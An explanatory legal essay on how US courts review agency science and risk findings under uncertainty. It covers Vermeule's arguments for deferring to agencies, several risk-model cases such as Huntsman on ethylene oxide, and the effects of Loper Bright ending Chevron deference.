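The usual justification for deference is that agencies employ experts and courts do not. Courts have traditionally deferred even more to agencies on statistics and modelling, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Huntsman* (2024). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* argues that judges should stop assuming agencies have the relevant expertise. In July 2025 the government reported that EPA was losing more than 3,700 employees, nearly 23% of its staff. The program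 suggests that courts ask whether the agency still has the relevant experts, whether it consulted them, and whether it had scientific grounds for departing from their advice.

### When neither choice has better support

Hard-look review works well if the agency had a good reason and can state it. Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, thinks that sometimes no such reason exists. Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, makes roughly the following argument:

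1. Congress has left a choice to the agency, and the agency has to make it now.
2. Nobody has a sound basis for attaching probabilities to the outcomes, and the agency has already gathered all the information that was worth its cost.
3. The agency therefore has no "first-order" reason, meaning a reason to prefer one option to the others. It does have a "second-order" reason to pick something, such as a legal deadline.
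4. A court that insists on a first-order reason would strike down any choice the agency made. The agency would have to keep trying forever or invent a reason.
5. A choice backed only by a second-order reason should therefore not count as "arbitrary" under the APA. Courts should uphold it, even if the agency flipped a coin.

His best example is the Secretary of the Interior's decision on whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as threatened. Biologists used to estimate the lizard's numbers by counting droppings, but that method had proved worthless, and a newer one based on catching and marking lizards was not yet reliable. The Secretary declined to list the lizard, saying that its populations were persisting. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected that conclusion, reasoning that a lack of evidence of decline is not evidence of persistence. Judge John Noonan dissented, writing that "in a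 guessing contest one might defer to the government umpire."

Vermeule points out that the record would not have supported the opposite finding either, and he offers this symmetry as a test. If the court would have to strike down either finding for lack of reasons, the agency probably has no reasons left that could decide between them. Expert disagreement that never resolves is another sign. He also suggests that courts ask the agency to state plainly that it has reached this point.

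The argument is sound if its premises hold. The law professor Richard Murphy, reviewing it for the online journal Jotwell, agreed that a reasonable explanation shouldn't depend on reasons that nobody can give. But the lizard case fits the argument less well than Vermeule suggests. The Secretary made a factual finding, unsupported by the evidence, that the populations persisted. He did not say that he couldn't tell and had to decide. A court can reject that finding and still let him reach the same result for an honest reason.

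The second example has a bigger problem, because the evidence was not evenly balanced and the agency was under less pressure to decide. In 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service removed Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the threatened list, although disease and a warming climate were killing the whitebark pine, which provides some of their food. The Service argued that bears adapt to other food and that nobody could predict how they would respond. The Ninth Circuit sent the decision back, comparing it to a coin flip. Vermeule treats this as another case with no evidence either way, but by his own account researchers had documented that more grizzlies died when the pines produced less food. The bears were also already protected, so the Service could apparently have kept them on the list while it did more research.

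Vermeule also criticizes the court in *New York v. NRC*, the used-fuel decision, for asking about probabilities over spans of time that no one can comprehend. That objection is sound for a repository 100,000 years from now, but weaker for a fire in a storage pool within 60 years of a plant's closing, which engineers can study.

Vermeule accepts one important limit on deference to agencies. When the National Park Service wanted to let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska, its own record showed that cheap studies would have answered many of the open questions, and he agrees with the court that ordered the Service to do a full environmental study. But when nobody can tell whether more research would help, he thinks courts should let the agency decide when to stop researching.

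In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Supreme Court would reverse "in an instant" a policy of flipping a coin to decide which immigrants could seek relief from deportation. Vermeule reads this narrowly, because the immigration board in that case had relied on an irrelevant factor and had not run out of relevant reasons, but an agency would be unwise to rely on that reading.

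### How pessimistic an agency may be

A more realistic choice for an agency is between planning for the worst outcome and hoping for the best one. Decision theorists call the first approach maximin, because it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The opposite, maximax, picks the option with the best possible outcome. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz described a range of rules between the two. In the simplest version, each option gets a score of

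α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome),

where α is a number from 0 for a pure optimist to 1 for a pure pessimist.

Suppose that permitting a new industrial process will gain $10 million if it is safe and lose $90 million if it is not, and that banning it will do neither. The score for permitting it is 10 × (1 − α) − 90 × α, or 10 − 100α. An agency with an α below 0.1 should permit the process, and one with a higher α should ban it.

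Vermeule argues that neither logic nor administrative law determines which α an agency should use unless a statute does, so courts should accept an optimistic agency as readily as a cautious one. He cites *Methow Valley*, which approved the end of the worst-case rule, and *Baltimore Gas*. *Baltimore Gas* supports him less than it seems to. He and Jacob Gersen describe the NRC's assumption about buried waste as maximally optimistic, but O'Connor approved it partly because the rest of the table was pessimistic, as Vermeule acknowledges in a footnote.

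The same reasoning also protects pessimistic assumptions, since it would let an agency choose how cautious to be where the statute is silent. That is hard to reconcile with Judge Ginsburg's decision in *Maine Lobstermen*. Hammond thinks Ginsburg went badly wrong. In her view, an agency that fills a gap with a protective assumption is combining technical and policy judgment, as EPA did in *Ethyl*, and a court should defer to it after a hard look. She adds that the fisheries agency asked for too much deference when it relied on *Baltimore Gas*.

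Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gives a reason why the choice of α may not be just a matter of taste. In *Maximin* (2020), he argues that the maximin rule is usually a poor guide because it ignores probabilities and can be very costly. It becomes more sensible when nobody can assign probabilities, one option has a far worse worst case than the others, and avoiding that option costs relatively little. If the possible loss in the example above were $90 billion instead of $90 million, an agency would ban the process unless its α were below about 1 in 9,000. All but near-pure optimists would then make the same choice, and the agency could give that agreement as its reason.

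Sunstein's argument helps only if the $90 billion loss is a credible possibility and a ban has no disastrous worst case of its own. So it gives agencies a good reason for caution in some cases of deep uncertainty, but they first need evidence about which outcomes are credible.

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), complain that agencies often issue expensive rules without estimating the benefits. They argue that an agency should write down its best guess and improve it as evidence arrives. In the example, an agency that bans the process is acting as though the chance of a loss were above 10%, whether or not it says so. The advantage of publishing "more than 10%" is that other people can challenge the figure.

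Vermeule answers that one can always get a number from an expert, but that the number may depend mostly on how one asks the question. This is a serious problem where nobody has relevant experience. The agency can reduce it by publishing the break-even figure (here 10%) and explaining why it thinks the true chance is higher or lower, without claiming to know the exact chance. But if its experts could equally well say 1% or 30%, the agency can't tell whether the true chance is above or below the break-even figure.

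### Invented reasons

Vermeule's fourth premise is that a court's demand for reasons can make agencies invent them. If judges ask why EPA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, the agency has a reason to answer that the science requires it, because that sounds better than saying it preferred to be safe. Wagner's "science charade" is the best-known account of how this happens. Even Conrad, a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, ranked her article among the decade's most significant on environmental regulation (*The Reverse Science Charade*, 2003).

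But Wagner's account also counts against giving agencies the greatest deference on science, since she blamed the charade partly on judges' reluctance to second-guess scientific claims. *Loper Bright* may have made this worse by removing deference on legal questions. The Harvard program says agencies now have more incentive to present conclusions as technical. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, whose politics are quite different, reports a similar warning from the law professor Aaron Nielson in *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* (2026).

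Courts can remedy both problems by accepting an openly stated policy choice where the statute allows one. An agency that can safely write "two dose curves fit equally well, and we chose the more protective one because the disease is fatal" has less need to pretend that science settled the question. It would be giving a real reason, although not a scientific one, so the court would not have to approve a coin flip. This means that first-order reasons run out less often than Vermeule implies, because Congress's purposes may favour one kind of error even when the data do not.

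Courts would still have to watch for dishonest claims of uncertainty. Vermeule replies that agencies can lie about anything, including probabilities, and that courts can use their usual methods to catch them. The Supreme Court did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the census, and experts disagreed about how many people would refuse to answer. Chief Justice Roberts held that choosing between reasonable policies under this uncertainty was the Secretary's job. But he sent the decision back because the agency had to give its real reason, and the stated one, that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, was "contrived".

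### Thin rationality review

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, extend the argument from these hard cases to nearly all agency decisions. They reason that because agencies have limited time, money and information, a sensible agency chooses an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best one. Comparing every alternative can take more time and money than a better choice justifies, and the agency may not know in advance whether another study would be worthwhile.

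Gersen and Vermeule add that the option with the highest expected benefit isn't always the best choice. Suppose one policy would save 10,000 lives, give or take 9,000, and another would save 9,999, give or take one. An agency could reasonably choose the second, because it gives up only one expected life for near certainty. They also argue that experts know things they cannot easily explain to judges. They conclude that "arbitrary" should mean "unreasoned", so a court should ask only whether the agency acted for some reason, which can include a reason for not looking further.

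They offer *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) as an example of what courts should avoid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had adopted a rule making it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, partly because the SEC had not chosen between competing estimates of its effects or even guessed at them. But the effects depended on how companies, investors and rivals would respond to one another under such a rule, and nobody had observed that.

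The argument about limited time is convincing, and the Supreme Court partly accepts it. The Court said in *State Farm* that an agency need not consider every alternative, and in *Fox* it didn't require the agency to prove that its new policy was the best. The argument about unspoken expertise is much weaker for risk findings. If an agency can ban a product because of something its experts know but can't explain, the manufacturer has nothing to rebut and a judge can't distinguish expertise from prejudice. The argument also conflicts with the rule that courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave. Experts who can't explain a hunch can at least describe the evidence behind it and how often such hunches have been right.

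### How often agencies lose

Gersen and Vermeule also claim that their approach describes what courts already do. Pierce (2026) calls *State Farm*'s version of the agency's duty "demanding", but Gersen and Vermeule regard that case as an outlier and cite win rates as evidence. They counted Supreme Court decisions and drew on two studies of lower courts. Thomas Miles and Sunstein's *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008) studied appeals involving EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. David Zaring's *Reasonable Agencies* (2010) combined earlier studies with new data on how courts review agencies' findings of fact.

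| Study | Decisions | How often the agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Gersen and Vermeule | 64 arbitrariness challenges in the Supreme Court from its 1982 term | 92%, or about 88% if one counts three losses that also involved statutory grounds |
| Miles and Sunstein | 653 published appeals from 1996 to 2006, of which 554 involved the labour board | 64% overall, and nearly 80% for EPA |
| Zaring | Earlier studies of several standards of review, plus new data | About 70%, whichever standard the court applied |

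These figures show that agencies usually win, but they are much weaker evidence of how demanding the courts are. If agencies expect a hard look, they will spend years preparing thick records and drop their weaker rules, and then win most of their cases. The Supreme Court figure is also biased because the Solicitor General, who represents the government there, can decline to appeal an agency's loss when its case is weak. Gersen and Vermeule admit that such selection effects could distort the numbers, but think that Zaring's steady 70% makes a large distortion unlikely. The rate could equally be steady because agencies and challengers adjust to whichever test applies.

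They also cite research showing that agencies still issue many rules, and that EPA took a year and a half on average. This is decent evidence that hard-look review has not paralysed rulemaking in general. But it leaves out rules that agencies never attempted, and EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the original Toxic Substances Control Act after losing the asbestos case.

None of the three studies separates decisions under deep uncertainty from ordinary ones, so a 70% success rate poorly predicts whether a disputed finding of catastrophic risk would survive review. The Supreme Court count also ends before several prominent government losses, including the census case and a 2020 decision against ending protection for immigrants who arrived as children.

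Miles and Sunstein found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and that Republican appointees did the reverse. Both tendencies were much stronger when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Gersen and Vermeule reply that justices of every outlook have written Supreme Court opinions upholding agencies. That shows they all defer sometimes, but not that they defer as readily to decisions they dislike. This partisan pattern is a good reason to worry about hard-look review under deep uncertainty, because a judge who wants to find a gap in an uncertain record nearly always can.

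## How courts examine a risk model

Agencies often fill gaps in the evidence with a model, a set of assumptions and equations that turns measurements into a prediction. In *Gulf South*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission used one to predict the risk to householders from data on rats. Every model leaves things out, so a challenger can always find something false in it. Courts therefore ask whether the agency used the model rationally, not whether the model is accurate. In *Appalachian Power Co v. EPA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit said it would reject a model only if the model "bears no rational relationship" to the data to which the agency applies it. The judges would check that each step of EPA's analysis made sense but would not do their own statistics.

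### Two models that survived

An earlier version of this test comes from *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), another case about lead in gasoline. EPA had set a limit of 1.10 grams per leaded gallon, and small refiners said many of them lacked the equipment to make good gasoline with so little lead. EPA's model treated all small refineries as one average refinery, which can be badly misleading. If half the refineries can make twice the high-octane ingredients they need and the other half can make none, the average refinery has enough, but half the real ones will not unless they can buy from the others.

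The D.C. Circuit upheld the model because refiners already traded these ingredients and EPA had good reason to expect them to trade credits for unused lead too. The court said it would reverse only if a model was "so oversimplified that the agency's conclusions from it are unreasonable". But it also held that an agency must justify a vital assumption even if nobody objected to it during the comment period.

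*Appalachian Power* concerned limits on nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power plants. Congress had let EPA tighten the limits if "more effective" burner technology was available. EPA collected data on 53 boilers that already had the new burners, derived two equations for how much the burners cut emissions, and used them to predict what other boilers could achieve. The power companies objected that the equations left out factors such as ageing equipment and furnace layout, and that the predictions were uncertain.

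The D.C. Circuit answered that a challenger has to identify a major missing variable and offer some evidence that it matters. Uncertainty alone was not enough either, because some data points always lie off the fitted line. The equations explained 73% of the variation for one type of boiler and 71% for the other, and 32 of the 53 boilers already met the new limits.

Both models predicted what an industry could achieve, and people can check such predictions fairly soon by looking at refineries and boilers. A prediction of how many people a chemical will kill is much harder to check.

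### A solid modelled as a gas

EPA lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), a case about MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam. EPA wanted to identify air pollutants that pose a high risk even in small quantities. To avoid modelling 189 pollutants separately, it modelled one imaginary gas, released at 20°C from a single 10-metre chimney at ten tons a year. The model predicted a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre in the air nearby, and EPA used that figure for every pollutant. It listed a chemical as high-risk if the figure was at least ten times the concentration a person could breathe for 70 years without ill effects. For MDI, EPA put that concentration at 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, so the ratio was about 100.

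But MDI is a solid at 20°C and even at 37°C. It hardly evaporates, and it usually spreads as fine particles. EPA replied that factories probably emitted it at higher temperatures, but offered no evidence. EPA had also dropped its plan to check the model against actual emissions, and then dismissed the industry's evidence that no factory emitted as much as ten tons a year.

Judge Ginsburg, who later wrote *Maine Lobstermen*, found no rational relationship "between the model and the molecule". He did not object to simplification as such. EPA admitted that treating many scattered leaks as one chimney usually overstates exposure, but he allowed it because the industry had not shown that MDI was unusual in this respect. He added that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. The listing also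 failed because the only known effect behind it was nasal irritation, which was nothing like the effects EPA had called serious.

### A test that EPA knew was wrong

By contrast, the model in the D.C. Circuit's *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998) understated the danger. Aluminium smelters produce a waste called spent potliner, which contains cyanide, arsenic and fluoride. EPA prohibited companies from burying it untreated and used a laboratory test to decide whether the treatment had worked. A technician crushed a sample, mixed it with a fluid and measured the poisons that dissolved. The test imitated conditions in a town landfill, where other rubbish would dilute the waste.

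The company that treated nearly all the potliner buried it in a landfill that held no other waste. The waste there stayed highly alkaline, and arsenic and fluoride dissolve more easily in alkaline conditions. The treated waste passed the laboratory test, but the liquid draining from the landfill contained 6.55 milligrams of arsenic per litre, against a limit of 5.0, and 2,228 milligrams of fluoride per litre, against a limit of 48.

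EPA conceded that the test was "not a good model" for these conditions, but continued to require it. The D.C. Circuit said it could not "make sense of EPA's conclusion" and vacated the treatment standard. It also vacated the ban on burying untreated potliner, because smelters might otherwise have had to close. It offered EPA time to write an interim standard.

*Columbia Falls* required the model to bear a rational relationship to "the reality it purports to represent", whereas *Appalachian Power* referred to the data. In most cases this difference does not matter, since the data are measurements of the reality.

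In both of EPA's losses, the challengers pointed to a physical fact that contradicted one of the model's assumptions, and EPA had no adequate answer, so the judges did not have to choose between rival scientific theories.

### How EPA modelled ethylene oxide

The challengers in the D.C. Circuit's *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. EPA* (2024) did ask for such a choice. Ethylene oxide is a gas that chemical plants use to make antifreeze, plastics and adhesives. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to tighten emission limits if the emissions pose an unacceptable risk to public health. In 2020 EPA tightened the limits for a group of chemical plants after finding that the most exposed neighbours faced a lifetime cancer risk four times what it generally accepts.

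EPA's usual ceiling is 100 in a million, so the estimate was about 400 in a million, or 1 in 2,500. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had its own model, which put the risk from ethylene oxide about 3,000 times lower. Under that model, the same neighbour's risk would be roughly 1 in 7.5 million, and EPA would have had no reason to act. The finding therefore depended on which model was better.

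EPA multiplied the amount of gas people breathed by the added cancer risk per unit of exposure. It had spent 18 years working out the second number, in these steps:

1. It chose a government study of workers who sterilized products with ethylene oxide between 1938 and 1986. It was by far the largest human study available, and it found higher risks of breast cancer and of lymphoid cancer, which affects white blood cells.
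2. It accepted the researchers' estimates of exposure before 1978. There were few direct measurements from those years, so the researchers had reconstructed exposures from later data and from records of each plant's sterilizers.
3. It fitted several candidate curves to the data on individual workers. Each curve showed how cancer risk rose with exposure.
4. It calculated two fit statistics for each curve. One measured how closely the curve matched the data, and the other how likely the observed result was to be due to chance.
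5. It compared the curves by eye at low doses. The fit statistics covered all doses, but a plant's neighbours breathe far less of the gas than its workers. EPA sorted the workers into bands by exposure, plotted the average for each band, and looked at which of the well-fitting curves came closest at the low end.
6. It chose a two-piece spline, which is two straight lines joined at a point called a knot. The line was steep at low exposures and shallower at high ones. EPA used the curve to estimate the risk at the levels neighbours breathe.

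The shape of the curve can greatly change the estimated risk at low doses. In a hypothetical example, a worker's cancer risk is 60% above normal at a dose of 10 and 80% above normal at a dose of 100. A spline with its knot at 10 rises 6 percentage points per unit of dose up to the knot, while a straight line from zero to the high-dose result rises only 0.8 points per unit. Both give the same risk at a dose of 100, but for a neighbour with a dose of 0.01 the spline predicts 7.5 times as much added risk.

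### The objections and EPA's answers

Huntsman, a chemical manufacturer, and two trade associations attacked nearly every step. These were their main objections:

| Objection | EPA's answer |
|---|---|
| The reconstructed exposures before 1978 were unreliable and probably too low | Plant records supported the estimates, which already allowed for improvements in work practices |
| EPA chose the curve by "simply eyeballing" the data | It calculated the fit statistics too, and its guidance and scientific advisers supported the visual check |
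| EPA should have counted the knot as a third estimated quantity when it scored the spline's fit | Two was correct, and counting three would not have changed the choice |
| A steep rise followed by a plateau makes no biological sense | Many other workplace carcinogens show the same pattern |
| The model predicted more lymphoid cancer deaths than these workers actually suffered | Texas had made too small an allowance for workers being healthier than the general population |
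| Studies of smokers, who inhale ethylene oxide, found no link with lymphoid cancer | Smoke contains other carcinogens, and the studies lacked the numbers needed to isolate this one |

The first objection could have greatly lowered the risk estimate. If workers had breathed five times as much gas as the researchers estimated, the same number of cancers would imply a risk per unit of exposure only a fifth as large. EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, had called some of the early estimates "unlikely" and "surprising". The board still thought this was the best dataset to use, and EPA explained why the odd figures were not errors.

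The objection about the knot seems right if EPA chose the knot's position to suit the data, since a curve with more adjustable parts will always fit better. In its *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (2024), the Texas agency argued that EPA had made a mathematical error and that proper calculations gave no reason to prefer EPA's model. EPA replied that it had picked, from the curves with good scores, the one that fit best at low doses. That is a fair answer, but it means the choice depended heavily on the visual comparison.

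The most interesting dispute was over Texas's test of the model against the number of deaths that had actually occurred. Workers are healthier on average than the general population, so a fair test has to start from a lower expected death rate. Texas had reduced the rate by 15 to 16%, while EPA said that, based on the data, the reduction should be 22 to 28%. If the general population's rate implied 100 deaths, Texas would expect about 85 without any effect from the gas, and EPA about 75. EPA's larger reduction weakens the Texas result, but it doesn't show whether EPA's model would pass a corrected test. The D.C. Circuit did not pursue the dispute because the challengers had not responded to EPA's explanation in their briefs.

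EPA rejected the Texas model because its single shallow line missed the steep rise in risk at low doses in the worker data. Texas had produced a graph on which the line appeared to fit the data, but only because Texas had moved the line upwards. EPA pointed out that on this graph a person with no added exposure would have twice the normal risk of cancer, which is impossible. This was a good objection to the graph, but EPA's spline model could still be wrong in some other way.

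### Why the court upheld EPA

Judge Bradley Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, gave EPA's evaluation of scientific data an "extreme degree of deference", which he said applied particularly to statistics and modelling. He acknowledged that the Texas model "may have advantages". EPA won because it had reasonably explained every step and the challengers could not identify any objection it had left unanswered.

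Peer review helped EPA in two ways. The judges could not tell whether the worker study was good enough, but they could see that the Science Advisory Board had endorsed it. They could also check whether EPA had followed the board's advice, such as its recommendation to build the curves from data on individual workers. The Texas assessment was still an unreviewed draft when the comment period closed in March 2020. After Texas finished it, EPA reopened the question, took comments on the Texas model and explained why it rejected that model, which removed the argument that EPA had ignored a serious alternative.

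The challengers lost several other points because their lawyers raised them in footnotes or too late. The ruling is therefore good evidence that EPA did its job carefully, but weak evidence about how dangerous ethylene oxide is.

### A new administration and the same curve

In 2024 EPA used the same risk value to set limits for about 90 plants that sterilize medical equipment and other products with ethylene oxide, but in March 2026 it proposed to rescind the risk-based limits. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) identifies two independent grounds for the proposal: that the Clean Air Act did not allow EPA to do a second risk review, and that EPA should not have relied on the 2016 risk value. The rescission still appeared to be only a proposal in early December 2026.

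The first ground is a question of law, and a court could accept it without looking at the model. The second reopens the dispute in *Huntsman*. According to Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026), EPA had estimated that the lifetime cancer risk near the worst sterilizers could reach 8,000 in a million, eighty times its usual ceiling. The agency expected the 2024 rule to cut cancer cases from eight a year to one every five years. If the true risk per unit were 3,000 times lower, as Texas thinks, the highest estimated risk would fall to about 3 in a million, and the risk-based limits would have little justification.

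*Huntsman* leaves EPA free to choose a model other than the spline. The court deferred to a reasoned choice, and a reasoned choice of a different model should receive the same deference. But under *Fox*, EPA must give a more detailed explanation when it contradicts its earlier factual findings, and here it has to rebut its own answers to the challengers. If it now accepts the Texas comparison of deaths, for example, it must explain why the larger allowance for healthy workers was wrong. Earthjustice and ten other groups argue that EPA has not explained its change of position. If EPA relies on uncertainty, *State Farm* requires it to explain why that uncertainty justifies rescinding the limits.

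A President can also temporarily exempt a plant from the limits without disputing the model, because the Act allows this on grounds of national security and unavailable technology. In *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, Lipton and Joselow (2026) counted 202 facilities that President Trump had exempted from various clean-air rules.

### How far ahead to look

An agency must also choose the period its model covers. In a 2001 case also named *Appalachian Power*, EPA used a model's growth rates for 2001–2010 to estimate the growth in power plant use between 1996 and 2007. The results were much too low for some states. The court sent the estimates back because EPA had not explained them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001).

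The choice matters most when the danger lasts far longer than anyone can predict. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the radiation standard for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. EPA had required it to keep a neighbour's dose below 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. EPA thought later predictions were too uncertain to be useful, and it had used the same period elsewhere. But Congress had told EPA to make its standard "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The Academy thought scientists could assess the site for about a million years, and that the greatest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years from now.

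The court vacated the 10,000-year cutoff. EPA's reasons might have been good enough under an ordinary statute, but this one required EPA to follow a specific body's scientific advice. In 2008 EPA kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem for the rest of the million years.

The same court accepted a much shorter period in 2013, when it upheld the listing of the polar bear as a threatened species. No statute required the Fish and Wildlife Service to look more than 45 years ahead, and the Service had chosen that period because it was as far as climate models could reliably predict. The models largely agreed until the middle of the century and diverged after that.

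### Models built on expert opinion

When a type of disaster has never happened, agencies have no past cases from which to estimate its probability. They sometimes use expert elicitation instead, a structured procedure in which analysts ask specialists for probabilities and reasons, then combine the answers. No court seems to have decided whether such an estimate can justify a ban by itself.

In the polar bear case, one of the models the Fish and Wildlife Service consulted relied on the judgment of a single biologist. The Service admitted that this model was preliminary and used it to support the general direction of the trend, not for its exact numbers. The court upheld the listing, but the Service also had physical evidence that the sea ice was melting.

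Yucca Mountain might have been a better test. In the 1990s the Energy Department asked ten experts how likely a volcano was to break through the repository. Their combined estimate was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a range from roughly 0.05 to 5. EPA's rules let the department ignore events less likely than 1 in 100 million per year, so the combined estimate was just above the cutoff and the range extended well above and below it. The government abandoned the site before any court reviewed the estimate.

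Courts have more experience with invented scenarios. An agency can use a hypothetical scenario, but it has to resemble the situation that the agency is regulating. The landfill test in *Columbia Falls* was based on a scenario in which a company carelessly dumps toxic waste in a town landfill. The D.C. Circuit had upheld that scenario in general but not for mineral wastes, because EPA had not shown that the scenario was rationally related to them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Edison Elec. Inst. v. EPA*. EPA also lost when it capped selenium in sewage sludge by assuming that people would spend a lot of time at sites they would probably seldom visit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Leather Indus. of Am., Inc. v. EPA*.

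Courts are more lenient when an agency had no better method available. The Environmental Law Reporter (1996) describes a case in which EPA judged the toxicity of a chemical vapour from tests on airborne droplets. The court accepted this because researchers could not measure the toxicity any other way, and it distinguished cases in which an agency makes unrealistic assumptions despite having better information. An agency that uses expert elicitation could make the same argument if it has first looked for real data.

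Judges could still follow most of the steps they followed in *Huntsman*. Instead of asking why EPA chose one study of workers, they could ask how the agency chose its experts and whether it left out people who were likely to disagree. They could also check whether the questions were clear, whether the agency answered its critics, and how it combined the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The average is about 10% and the median is 1%, so if the agency acts on anything above 5%, its decision depends on which it uses. A court should expect the agency to report all three answers and defend its choice of average or median.

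Checking a model's fit to the data no longer works when the data are opinions gathered by elicitation. EPA could compare its curve with cancers among real workers, but a model can match opinions perfectly and still be wrong about the world. The test in *Appalachian Power*, which compares the model with the data, therefore becomes too easy to pass, and courts cannot make the comparison with reality in *Columbia Falls* until the disaster happens.

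Judges can still check what the experts assumed about the present. The industry could show that MDI is a solid without waiting to see whether anyone fell ill. An agency can also test its experts on similar questions with known answers. A geologist who has accurately predicted small eruptions deserves more trust than one who has not, although that skill may not extend to kinds of eruption nobody has seen.

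## What Loper Bright changed and what it left alone

In *Huntsman*, decided in 2024 a few weeks after *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference, the D.C. Circuit still deferred heavily to EPA's choice of curve. The two decisions are consistent because *Loper Bright* changed how judges interpret statutes but not how they review scientific evidence. However, almost every risk finding applies a vague statutory word to scientific facts, and judges disagree about which kind of review applies to that step.

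The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a rule that made some herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their fishing. Two appeals courts had used *Chevron* to uphold it. The Court overruled *Chevron* in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts for six justices, and sent the cases back without deciding who should pay the observers.

### The holding

Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to decide all relevant questions of law. The section sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and factual findings, but none for questions of law. Roberts thought that omission was deliberate, because judges already regarded legal questions as theirs to decide when Congress passed the APA in 1946. He added that section 706 treats statutes and the Constitution alike, and that courts don't defer to agencies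 on what the Constitution means.

Roberts also rejected Chevron's assumption that Congress leaves unclear points to the agency. He reasoned that many ambiguities are accidental, and that judges routinely resolve unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency. They do it by finding the best reading, and no other reading is permissible. If a judge concludes that "endanger" means probable harm, EPA loses, even if its broader reading was reasonable.

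Judges can still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive without deferring to it. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a reading carries more weight if the agency considered the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. A reading may be especially useful if it dates from soon after the statute passed or rests on facts within the agency's expertise. For example, EPA could tell a court that if "endanger" required observed harm, nobody could act for decades, because the cancers at issue take 20 years to appear.

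*Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions in place. A holding that upheld a particular agency action under *Chevron* remains precedent, and the court's use of *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn it. Three days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court held that the six-year deadline for APA suits starts running when a rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. A new company can therefore challenge a decades-old rule, unless the statute behind the rule sets its own deadline.

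### When Congress leaves the choice to the agency

The best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, and the Supreme Court described several ways Congress can do so. Congress may expressly tell an agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the NRC defines it by regulation. Congress may also tell an agency to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In a footnote, the Court cited a water pollution provision that depends on "the judgment of" EPA's Administrator.

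The court must then decide where the agency's discretion ends and check that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which Roberts cited, is an example. Congress had told EPA to regulate certain emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA found that it was, without considering cost at that stage. The Supreme Court agreed that "appropriate" is a flexible word, but held that EPA could not reasonably find regulation appropriate without considering cost. EPA could still decide how much weight to give cost.

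Health standards under the Clean Air Act are among the clearest delegations. The Act requires the level that "in the judgment of the Administrator" is needed to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit left a strict soot standard in place despite the new administration's request to strike it down (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). According to *A Trump Rollback Hits a Roadblock*, the panel unanimously rejected an argument that the statute would be an unconstitutional delegation if EPA could not consider cost and feasibility.

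This part of *Loper Bright* is weak because the Court never explained how to tell an ambiguous word, which judges must interpret for themselves, from a flexible one, which the agency may apply at its discretion. The Court gave examples and left the lower courts to work out the distinction.

### Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, said that the majority had given itself power over every open question of regulatory law, "no matter how expertise-driven or policy-laden", in words quoted by Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*. Her best evidence is a set of questions from real cases:

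- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates any "protein" as a biological product. Does a chain of amino acids count if it has no specific, defined sequence?
- The Fish and Wildlife Service can protect a "distinct population segment" of a species. Are Washington State's western gray squirrels distinct because they live apart from the others, or not distinct because their genes are much the same?
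- Congress ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, where tourists fly over in small aircraft. How quiet must it be, in how much of the park, and for how many hours a day?

Each of these is formally a question about what a word means, but a dictionary does little to answer it. Biologists can measure how far the squirrels live from their relatives and how much their genes differ, but those measurements don't show which difference Congress cared about. Kagan thought that when legal interpretation can't settle such a question, Congress would rather leave the choice to officials who know the subject and answer to a President. She expected judges to dominate every field of regulation from now on, including the development of AI.

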